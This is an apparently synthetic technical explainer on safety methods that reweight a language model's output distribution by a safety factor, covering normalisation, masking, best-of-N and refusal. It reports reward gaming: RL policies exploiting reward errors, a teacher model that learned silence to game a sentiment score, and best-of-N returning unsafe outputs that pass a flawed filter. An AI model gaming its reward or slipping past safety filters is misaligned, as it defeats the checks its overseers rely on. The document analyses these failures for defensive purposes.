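# Multiplying a base model by safety factors and the normalisation problem

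## The base model, the safety factor and the normalising constant

A generative model produces text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. That distribution usually includes outputs that nobody wants a deployed system to produce, such as working instructions for a weapon. One family of safety methods leaves the model unchanged but multiplies its probability for each possible output by a factor that is small or zero for unsafe outputs, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the factor is zero for unsafe outputs and one for the rest, the new distribution excludes unsafe outputs and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others.

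The normalisation problem arises when the product of the base model and the safety factors is rescaled to sum to one. The normalising constant is a sum over every output the model could produce, and a language model can produce far too many to add up. Practical methods therefore approximate the constant or avoid computing it, and some of these shortcuts produce a distribution quite different from the intended one. Image models have the same problem, but it is easiest to see in text.

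### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and these probabilities sum to one. To get the probability of a whole text, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it, and include the special token that marks the end. If three tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the end marker then has probability 0.5, the text has probability 0.005. In general, for a text x with tokens x₁ to x_T, the last being the end marker,

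p₀(x) = p₀(x₁) · p₀(x₂ | x₁) · … · p₀(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

Here p₀ is the base model, the pretrained model without modification. Every term depends on the prompt, which the formulas omit to save space.

The base model has no normalisation problem because, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) explains, if the probabilities at every next-token step sum to one, so do the probabilities of whole texts. This holds only if texts end with probability one. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, describe a coin that shows only heads forever after an initial head, while after an initial tail each further step ends the sequence with probability one half. Finite sequences then have only half of the total probability, and the other half goes to the infinite sequence of heads. A cap on length prevents this, and everything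 below assumes one.

Sampling from the base model is equally simple. Draw a first token, append it, draw the next, and stop at the end marker.

### The target distribution

The safety factor φ is a non-negative function of a complete output. Multiplying and rescaling gives the target distribution π:

π(x) = p₀(x) φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) φ(x), summed over all outputs x

The notation for p₀, φ and Z follows *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). Z is the normalising constant, or partition function. Zhao and colleagues note that each prompt has its own Z, because different prompts induce different distributions over outputs.

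Most of the literature uses one of two forms of φ. One is a hard constraint, which sets φ to 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for all others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse (the printed formula has the two values swapped). Texts with a curse get probability zero, and all other texts keep their base probability, divided by Z. The result is the base model conditioned on the output being acceptable, and Z is the probability that a random output of the base model is acceptable.

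The soft form is φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β), where r is a reward, typically a score from a model trained on human judgements, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reward counts. Lowering an output's reward by one point divides its probability relative to other outputs by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The factor is never zero, so it never rules out an output entirely. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model aims for the same distribution, the normalised product of the base model and φ, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian posterior with the base model as the prior.

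A small example will serve throughout. The base model's first token is either A or B, each with probability 0.5. Every completion of A is acceptable, and 1% of the completions of B are (by probability, not by count). The safety factor is a hard constraint. Then

Z = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

and the target gives B a probability of 0.005 / 0.505, or 0.0099. B was half of the base model's output and is about a hundredth of the target's, although the constraint does not forbid B.

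### Why Z is hard to compute

Calculating Z took one line of arithmetic there because the set-up had already reduced all the completions to two numbers. A real model provides no such summary. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the simple example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". The model can easily compute the probability of "love" after any particular opening, but the overall probability requires a sum over all openings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

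*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that computing Z exactly is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof builds a model around such a formula with m true-or-false variables. The model first writes m random bits, which represent an assignment of the variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text at once; if not, it adds one more symbol and then ends. Every next-token probability is quick to compute. Now take as the constraint that the text must end at position m + 1. Z is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, so a fast way to compute Z would also be a fast way to count the solutions. The problem is hard even with this simple constraint because the model's next token can depend on everything before it.

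Some cases are easy. If the constraint is only that the output starts with certain words, we can sample as usual starting from those words. If the base model is finite-state, meaning its next-token probabilities depend only on a bounded summary of the past, we can compute Z for constraints of this kind with dynamic programming, but modern language models are not finite-state.

The hardness result is also about exact computation in the worst case, and real chatbots aren't built to encode the formula-checking problems behind it. A rough estimate of Z often takes little compute, since one can draw outputs from the base model and average φ over them. In the A/B example, 10,000 draws would put Z within about 0.005 of its true value (one standard error). Estimating a single Z for a single prompt is therefore often manageable, but generating text from the target requires much more.

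### The lookahead value

Let s be a partial output. The lookahead value V(s) is the average of the safety factor over the base model's completions of s:

V(s) = Σ p₀(c | s) φ(sc), summed over all completions c

For a hard constraint, V(s) is the probability that the base model will produce an acceptable output if it continues from s. V equals Z before anything is written and φ once the output is complete.

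V determines how the target behaves token by token. The target's probability of starting with s is the sum of π over all outputs that start with s:

π(s) = Σ p₀(s) p₀(c | s) φ(sc) / Z = p₀(s) V(s) / Z

To get the target's probability for the next token t, divide π(st) by π(s). Z cancels, and what remains is

π(t | s) = p₀(t | s) · V(st) / V(s)

So the target's next-token probability is the base model's, raised or lowered by how much the token changes the prospects of a good ending. Probabilists call this Doob's h-transform, which *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) traces to Doob's 1957 work. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) derives it for hard constraints in two lines from Bayes' rule, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves it for any non-negative factor.

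| First token | Base probability | V after the token | Base probability × V | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9901 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.505 | 1 |

The entries in the fourth column sum to V at the start, which is Z. At every later step the corresponding entries sum to V(s), because V(s) is the average of V(st) over the base model's next tokens t. The target's next-token probabilities therefore sum to one without further normalisation. A perfect V would solve the normalisation problem, because a sampler could use it to draw exactly from the target, left to right, as it does from the base model.

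The normalisation problem remains, because V(s) is the normalising constant Z of a new problem in which s has been added to the prompt. A sampler that needs V for every candidate token at every step therefore needs a new normalising constant for each candidate. The averaging rule can compute them all by working backwards from complete outputs, but the number of possible partial outputs is multiplied by the vocabulary size with each additional token. *LatticeBridge* (2026), which concerns sequences under structural constraints, shows why the usual shortcut of tabulating V fails. A finite automaton can track the constraint, and a table over its states would be small, but V also depends on the neural network's internal state, which is continuous and so cannot be covered by a finite table.

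Without V, an algorithm may have to score a very large number of outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues consider algorithms that can only draw complete outputs and score them, and they hide a small, random set of high-reward outputs among bit strings. Any algorithm that gets moderately close to the target on all such problems must score a number of outputs proportional to C, an upper bound on the ratio of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. For a hard constraint this ratio is 1/Z. If one output in a million is acceptable, blind search is impractical, and information about partial outputs becomes very useful. Their result covers the worst case for the soft form of φ, so it does not rule out faster methods that exploit the structure of a particular model.

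### When Z matters

Some questions do not involve Z at all. For two outputs x and y to the same prompt,

π(x) / π(y) = p₀(x) φ(x) / (p₀(y) φ(y))

If two outputs both satisfy a hard constraint, the ratio of their probabilities under the target is the same as under the base model. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the base model makes the South America sentence 100 times as likely as the Africa sentence, and both pass the constraint, the ratio under the target is also exactly 100. This is a good argument for choosing this target over other ways of enforcing the same rule, because it preserves the model's knowledge among acceptable outputs.

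Comparing target probabilities between prompts requires Z. Suppose an acceptable answer has base probability 0.01 under each of two prompts, so that the product p₀(x)φ(x) is the same for both. If Z is 0.5 for the first prompt, the answer's target probability is 0.02. If Z is 0.01 for the second, the answer is the only acceptable one, and its target probability is 1.

Estimates of risk need Z as well, because under a hard constraint 1 − Z is the probability that the base model's output is unacceptable. A small sample gives a poor estimate of this probability when failures are rare. If the model fails once in a million outputs, 10,000 draws will almost certainly show no failures, and the estimate of Z will be 1. The absolute error is tiny, but over a billion queries it amounts to about a thousand unpredicted failures.

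Token-by-token sampling needs the ratios V(st)/V(s), and most of the practical difficulty comes from there.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

Two measures recur in this literature. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average, over samples from p, of the log of the ratio of p's probability to q's. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. For the first token in the running example, the target's probabilities are 0.9901 and 0.0099, and the base model's are both 0.5. The divergence from target to base is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while from base to target it is 1.62 nats. The second number is larger because the base model often outputs B, which is rare under the target.

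Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For the first token it is 0.5 − 0.0099, or about 0.49. Unlike KL, it directly bounds how much the probability of an event can differ. If a sampler is within 0.01 of the target in total variation, then no event, including any kind of harmful output, has a probability more than one percentage point higher under the sampler than under the target. One percentage point may still be far too much for rare catastrophes.

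For a hard constraint, the KL divergence from the target to the base model has a very short form. Under π every output is acceptable, so φ = 1 and π(x)/p₀(x) = 1/Z for every x that can occur. The log of this ratio is the same everywhere, and hence

KL(π ‖ p₀) = −log Z

In the example, this divergence is 0.68 nats. The choice of first token accounts for 0.64, and the remaining 0.05 (the figures are rounded) comes from the rare cases where the output begins with B and must avoid 99% of B's completions. The divergence would be 0.01 if the base model's outputs were acceptable 99% of the time, and 6.9 if they were acceptable one time in a thousand. The divergence in the opposite direction, from base to target, is infinite whenever the base model can produce an unacceptable output.

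Kim and colleagues also show that the target distribution π is the smallest change to the base model p₀ that satisfies the constraint. For any distribution p that outputs only acceptable texts, KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL(p ‖ π) − log Z. The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when p = π, so the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model is −log Z.

### Wrong target, wrong sampler

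For any given text, p₀(x)φ(x) is easy to evaluate, but this doesn't provide a way to sample from π left to right, as the base model generates text. Kim and colleagues prove that some targets have no efficient left-to-right model if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Suppose a base model writes logic puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution, and the constraint accepts only correct solutions, which are quick to check. An efficient left-to-right model of the target would have to identify which puzzles have a solution before writing one. It would then solve in polynomial time a problem that has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. So in general one has to approximate π or use more computation when generating.

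The target may therefore fail to capture what people want, or the sampler may fail to match the target. Korbak and colleagues urge keeping these two problems separate. The problems behave differently in the running example.

Suppose first that the classifier behind φ is flawed and passes one in ten of B's unacceptable completions. V(B) then rises from 0.01 to 0.109, and Z rises to 0.5545. Even a perfect sampler would return an unacceptable text 8.9% of the time. Better sampling cannot lower that figure, because the error is in the target distribution.

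Now suppose the classifier is perfect, but the sampler picks the first token with the base model's probabilities and only then steers towards an acceptable ending, as methods that block tokens one at a time can do. Every output is acceptable, but half of them begin with B, about fifty times the share in the target distribution, and the total variation distance from the target is 0.49. A test that only counts unsafe outputs would not detect this difference.

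Sampling error can affect safety as well as quality when the classifier that defines the target is flawed. With the crude sampler, half of the outputs begin with B, and 91% of the completions of B that pass the flawed classifier are unacceptable, so about 45% of all outputs are unacceptable. With exact sampling from the same target, the figure is only 8.9%, because few outputs begin with B, which is where the classifier makes its mistakes.

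## Choosing the safety factor, and whether to renormalise or refuse

The safety factor φ determines which outputs lose probability and which features of the base model are kept. It can't make up for a classifier that passes unsafe outputs. The harm from these mistakes depends partly on where the removed probability goes. The target distribution spreads it over the remaining outputs, but a system can instead refuse with that probability.

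### Filters, scores and rewards

A hard filter preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the outputs that pass. Most safety classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, so a filter built on one needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a text that scores 0.51 keeps its full weight, while one that scores 0.49 is removed.

Using the score itself as the factor avoids this jump:

φ(x) = P(safe | x)

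By Bayes' rule, the target is then the base model's distribution given the label "safe", and Z is the average score. Outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, and an output with a score of 0.5 loses half its weight relative to one with a score of 1. However, this factor excludes an output only if the classifier is certain it is unsafe. If half of the base model's outputs score 1 and the other half score 0.1, the second half still makes up 9% of the target.

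The exponentiated reward, φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β), preserves the base model's probability ratio between outputs with equal rewards. A very large β recovers the base model, and a β near zero puts almost all the probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Zhao and colleagues treat classifier labels and exponentiated rewards as special cases of the same form. If r is the logarithm of the classifier's score, β = 1 makes the factor the score itself, and β = 0.5 makes it the score squared. Squaring the score cuts the 9% above to about 1%.

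If the safety factor φ(x) is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so π(x) is at most p₀(x)/Z. With Z = 0.9, for example, no output's probability rises by more than about 11%. A factor of exp(r/β) gives no such limit unless the reward r has an upper bound.

To impose several requirements, multiply their factors:

φ(x) = φ₁(x) · φ₂(x) · … · φₖ(x)

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) writes the same product as a sum of energies, where an energy is the negative logarithm of a probability or factor. A product of hard filters is itself a hard filter. Two filters that each pass 90% of outputs together pass between 80% and 90%. If no output passes every filter, Z is zero and the target distribution is undefined. Soft factors can count the same evidence twice. If two classifiers trained on the same data both give a text 0.1, the product is 0.01, even though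 the second score may add almost no information.

### Constraints on averages

Some requirements apply to the distribution and not to any single output. A model that almost never writes biographies of women may be biased, even though no single biography of a man is. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced Generation with Distributional Control for such cases. The user chooses features f₁, f₂ and so on, and sets a target average for each. For a yes-or-no feature, an average of 1 is a hard constraint that every output must meet, and an average of 0.5 means that half of the outputs should have the feature.

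Many distributions may have the right averages. The method takes the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, which has the form

π(x) = p₀(x) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) / Z

with one number λ per feature. Outputs with the same features keep their ratios. If all the constraints are hard, the factor reduces to a filter. If only some are, the corresponding λ may have to go to infinity, and a large finite value is a good approximation.

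With one yes-or-no feature, λ can be calculated directly. Khalifa and colleagues' base model, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and they wanted 50%. The odds have to rise from 0.08 to 1, so exp(λ) is 12.5. After rescaling, every biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before and every other biography 0.54 times as likely. With several features, the method draws a large sample from the base model, weights each text by its factor, and adjusts the λs until the weighted averages match the goals.

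The target meets the 50% goal by construction, apart from errors in fitting λ, but sampling from it is harder. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model towards it with distributional policy gradients, and 35.6% of that model's biographies were about women. When they also required every subject to be a scientist, 74.7% were scientists and 28.8% were women.

Fitting λ can fail too. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, use the same exponential target. In simulations with more than 30 simultaneous constraints, they usually found no solution for λ, because no reweighting of their sample had all the required averages. Their alternative skips λ and trains the model with a penalty for missing those averages. It removed most of the error with up to a thousand constraints. On children's stories from a nine-billion-parameter model, it reduced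 gender imbalance by over three times as much as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but left the model further from the base model.

### Setting a limit on expected harm

A constraint on an average can also be an upper limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start with a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm. They look for the distribution with the highest average reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, whose average cost is at most a budget τ. The solution uses the factor

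φ(x) = exp( (r(x) − λc(x)) / β )

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of harm, measured in reward. Outputs with the same net score r − λc keep their ratio.

The right λ minimises a function of one variable:

g(λ) = β · (average of log Z over prompts) + λτ

The slope of g is the budget τ minus the average cost under the target for that λ. Raising λ never raises this cost, so a binary search can find the right value. The search increases λ if the cost is over budget, decreases it if the cost is under, and stops when they match. If λ = 0 meets the budget, no penalty is needed. To estimate Z, the method draws several outputs from the base model for each of a small set of calibration prompts and reuses their scores for every λ it tries.

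Suppose all outputs have the same reward, unsafe outputs have cost 1 and safe ones cost 0, and β = 1. If the base model is unsafe 10% of the time and the budget is 1%, the odds of an unsafe output must fall from 1/9 to 1/99, which requires λ = log 11, or about 2.4. With the same λ, a hostile prompt on which the base model is unsafe 99.9% of the time still produces an unsafe output 98.9% of the time. The budget holds on average over prompts like those in the calibration set, and a few hostile prompts barely change that average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between calibration and deployment is a problem. They suggest recalibrating on resampled prompt sets and using one of the higher values of λ, but they haven't analysed this.

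Chittepu and colleagues tested the method mainly with best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete outputs and returns the one with the highest score, here r − λc. On two models with about three billion parameters each, values of λ below the calibrated one exceeded the budget, and values above it met the budget but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. When GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs, its ratings differed little between the calibrated λ and no penalty at all. They attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if the cost model penalised things that the judge doesn't consider harmful. They describe the method as a heuristic for token-by-token sampling, since an exact version would need the lookahead value.

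### What multiplication cannot do

If the base model gives an output zero probability, the target does too, whatever the safety factor. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ has the same effect in practice, because no sample will ever contain the output. Smith and colleagues could raise the share of an outcome that their base model produced once in a thousand samples, but their methods did worse as the outcome became rarer. So a safety factor can't make a model give a careful answer that the base model effectively never produces.

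Multiplying by a safety factor also can't correct the factor's errors in judging outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about models that predict observations. One can condition such a model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, since a thief may have put a screen in front of the camera. Similarly, a safety filter conditions on the classifier's approval, not on safety. How reliably that approval indicates safety depends on what the base model was likely to write.

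### Renormalise or refuse

Suppose a filter passes 1% of unsafe outputs and 98% of safe ones, and 10% of the base model's outputs on ordinary prompts are unsafe. Unsafe outputs that pass have a total probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and safe outputs that pass have 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. The normalising constant Z is the sum, 0.883, so the renormalised target produces unsafe outputs 0.001/0.883 ≈ 0.11% of the time.

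On a hostile prompt the base model is unsafe 99.9% of the time. The passing probabilities are now 0.00999 for unsafe outputs and 0.00098 for safe ones, so Z is about 0.011. Dividing by Z gives a target that is unsafe 91% of the time. The filter's error rates haven't changed, but the base model produces very few safe outputs for it to pass.

The alternative is to draw one output and refuse if the filter blocks it, which skips the division by Z.

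| Base model unsafe | Z | Unsafe after renormalising | Unsafe if blocked outputs become refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.883 | 0.11% | 0.10% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 0.495 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 0.020 | 50% | 0.99% | 98.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 91% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

If the filter passes 1% of unsafe outputs and the system refuses whenever an output is blocked, at most 1% of its responses are unsafe. Renormalising instead can push that rate close to 100%. Defining the target as the acceptable distribution closest to the base model assumes that the system must always answer, which leaves out the option of refusing.

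A small Z is therefore a warning, and a system can estimate Z without knowing which outputs are unsafe, by counting how many pass the filter. A small Z doesn't prove danger, because a filter that wrongly blocks most medical answers would also have a small Z on medical prompts. The 1% ceiling assumes that the filter's error rate stays the same under attack. An attacker who finds outputs that the filter misjudges can make the results less safe than the table shows.

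There are intermediate options between one try and unlimited tries. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, allow up to R tries before refusing, which gives

refusal rate = (1 − Z)ᴿ

and an unsafe rate at most R times that of a single try. R = 1 turns all the blocked probability into refusals, and R = ∞ renormalises. In the example above, three tries reduce refusals on ordinary prompts from 11.7% to 0.16%, while the unsafe rate on the hostile prompt rises from 1% to 3%. That looks like a good trade. With 100 tries the hostile prompt gives an unsafe output 61% of the time.

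Kalai and colleagues apply the formula to a group of models, some of which may be untrustworthy, and use no safety classifier. They draw an output from a randomly chosen model and usually reject it if too few of the others assign it a high probability. If s models are safe, the risk is at most R times their average risk, even if the rest are malicious. But the output distributions of even benign language models may overlap very little, which makes Z small and refusals frequent.

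*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) also limits the number of tries, and filters each output by comparing its probability under the main model with its probability under a guide model. The guide was trained only on texts from the permitted domain and never sees the prompt, so a hostile prompt can't influence it. The filter accepts the output if the log-ratio per token is at most k. With T tries, the system produces an output y of n tokens with probability at most T · exp(kn) times the guide's probability for y, whatever the prompt. Text that is extremely unlikely under the guide therefore stays unlikely, but the guide also can't use any helpful context in the prompt.

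### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

With an unbounded reward, a few extreme errors can dominate the target distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a model trained with a KL penalty to maximise a reward that is the sum of an output's true utility and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed but the utility is not, a model can have arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet have average utility no better than the base model's.

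Suppose the probability that an output's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then have probability one in a billion, and their average is 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Rewards above a million are far rarer, but raising their probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed for the same gain goes to zero.

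When a heavy-tailed reward is exponentiated, the sum that defines Z is infinite for every β, so the target distribution doesn't exist. Capping output length makes Z finite, but a few extreme outputs may then dominate it. A hard filter that keeps only outputs above a reward threshold also fails if the error's tail is heavy enough, because the average utility of the outputs that pass falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

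Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. One model's rewards were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it wasn't an attractive exploit. They couldn't search every sequence, and future reward models may behave differently. Their theorem shows that bad models with low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them.

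A bounded reward prevents this failure, although it could distort a task such as stock trading, where extreme gains and losses matter. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises utility without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, but they think this independence does not hold in practice.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms the problem with KL and replaces it with the Rényi divergence, which approaches KL as its parameter α approaches 1. Larger values of α penalise large increases in an output's probability much more heavily. With α = 2, the penalties for the two shifts in the example are 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the penalty now increases further into the tail. The resulting factor grows as a power of the reward instead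 of exponentially, and is zero below a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

### When the base model is only an imitation

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its base, but the base model only approximates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such an imitation may not keep behaviour acceptable. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitation can't rule the action out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. A new model with the same probabilities as the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person.

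Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simple ones more weight. They show that when something unprecedented happens, the imitator assigns enough probability to the person switching to a simple new behaviour for a reward-maximising policy to exploit. Switching to a nearly optimal policy increases the KL divergence from the imitator by at most roughly the length of a short program that describes the reward and the triggering event. This bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen, although simple unprecedented events very slowly become rarer.

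The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to play both a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Once the silence was established, continuing it used almost no further KL. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons.

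Since KL = −log Z, a budget of 10 nats is enough to condition the base model on something it does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this. It is better to set the budget for the whole conversation than per token, because a single divergence from the base model can have a lasting effect.

The theorem's imitator is not a practical algorithm, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systems were then too weak to show the full failure. In the experiment, silence happened to be simple and well rewarded, so the result didn't test their claim that nearly optimal policies are simple in general. A KL penalty does protect against some behaviour, because anything impossible under the base model stays impossible at any finite KL. The argument hardly applies to a safety filter with Z near 1, because such a filter can't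 make any behaviour much more likely than it was under the base model.

One proposed solution is a form of refusal. The system keeps every model of the trusted person that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually sum to less than one. Instead of rescaling them, the system asks a human for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this cautious imitator is guaranteed to stay close to the person. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute the imitator.

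### Safety hacking in best-of-N

Many systems draw N outputs, discard those that fail a safety classifier, and return the remaining output with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the classifier passes unsafe outputs by mistake. If 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that pass the classifier and have a higher reward than any safe output, the system returns an unsafe output 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% with N = 500.

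More generally, the unsafe share approaches 100% as N grows if high rewards are sufficiently more common among the unsafe outputs that pass than among the safe ones. This can happen even when the classifier and the reward model are both very accurate on average. In a toy simulation, the unsafe share rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the passing outputs did not produce a similar rise.

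The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful test prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier, HarmBench's, to judge which were really unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256, while with Skywork it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the responses.

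Penalising distance from the filtered distribution limits the damage. Wachi and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence with α = 2, and prove a bound on the unsafe share that doesn't grow with N. The bound does grow as Z, the filter's pass rate, shrinks. The penalty can't remove mistakes already in the filtered distribution, and it isn't always safer. With Skywork at N = 256, the penalised method was unsafe 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for plain best-of-N. The analysis covers independent draws from a fixed model. Wachi and colleagues suspect that methods that repeatedly steer generation towards high scores could amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they haven't tested this.

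## Blocking unsafe tokens one step at a time

Enforcing a hard constraint takes the least computation when it is applied to each token as the model generates text. Before drawing a token, the sampler sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one. A token is forbidden if no acceptable output starts with the text so far followed by that token. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this method, also known as masking, locally constrained decoding.

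Masking needs a filter that can judge unfinished text. Grammars and lists of banned words work because a program can track which continuations remain possible. A classifier for complete texts usually doesn't work. It would accept some continuation of almost any opening, so there is hardly anything to block until the last few tokens.

### Speed and guaranteed form

Masking is fast. It added 8% to the time per token when Dang and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write function calls. Redrawing whole outputs until one passes takes 1/Z draws on average, or a thousand if Z is 0.001. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking also guarantees that every finished output satisfies the constraint, since the end marker stays forbidden until the text is acceptable. These two advantages explain why OpenAI's API and open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar offer constrained decoding.

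The guarantee covers only outputs that finish. A model can take only legal steps and still fail, for example by opening brackets until it reaches the length limit. In tests by Dang and colleagues with a limit of 128 tokens, between 95% and 99% of outputs met the constraint. They raised this to 100%, with almost no extra overhead, by also forbidding tokens that leave too little room for a valid ending.

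Software errors are another risk. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives one masking algorithm a computer-checked proof, citing bugs in carefully engineered systems. A word ban also has to cover every token sequence the model could use to spell the word, and there are often several.

### The distribution that masking produces

Let m(s) be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens after the partial output s. This is the mass that survives masking at that step. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by m(s), so an acceptable output x has probability

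q(x) = p₀(x) / M(x)

where M(x) is the product of the surviving masses at every step on the way to x. The target divides by Z instead. Therefore

q(x) = π(x) · Z / M(x)

The average of M over masked outputs is Z if every run finishes. Masking makes outputs with M below Z too common and those with M above Z too rare.

This happens because masking gives the blocked probability to the remaining tokens at the step where the block occurred, while the target distribution spreads it over all acceptable outputs. Masking therefore keeps that probability in the same branch, however unlikely the branch's acceptable endings were.

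Dang and colleagues give an example in which the base model generates three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The three acceptable outputs have equal base probabilities, so the target gives each of them 1/3. Under masking, the first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 1, the other two bits must be 0, so 100 appears half the time. After a 0, the second bit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1 and determines the third, so 010 and 001 each appear a quarter of the time.

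| Output | Base probability | Surviving mass at each step | M | Masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The error can be much larger in longer outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five-bit strings, where a string starting with 0 must contain only zeros and a string starting with 1 can continue freely. Masking produces 00000 half the time, although the target probability is 1/17. With 20 bits, masking would still produce the all-zero string half the time, but the target probability would be about one in 524,000.

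In the A/B example, both first tokens have acceptable completions, so masking behaves like the crude sampler described earlier, and half of its outputs begin with B. Outputs that begin with A have M = 1 and receive 0.505 times their target probability. After B, masking removes 99% of the probability. If this happens in a single step, outputs that begin with B have M = 0.01 and receive 50.5 times their target probability.

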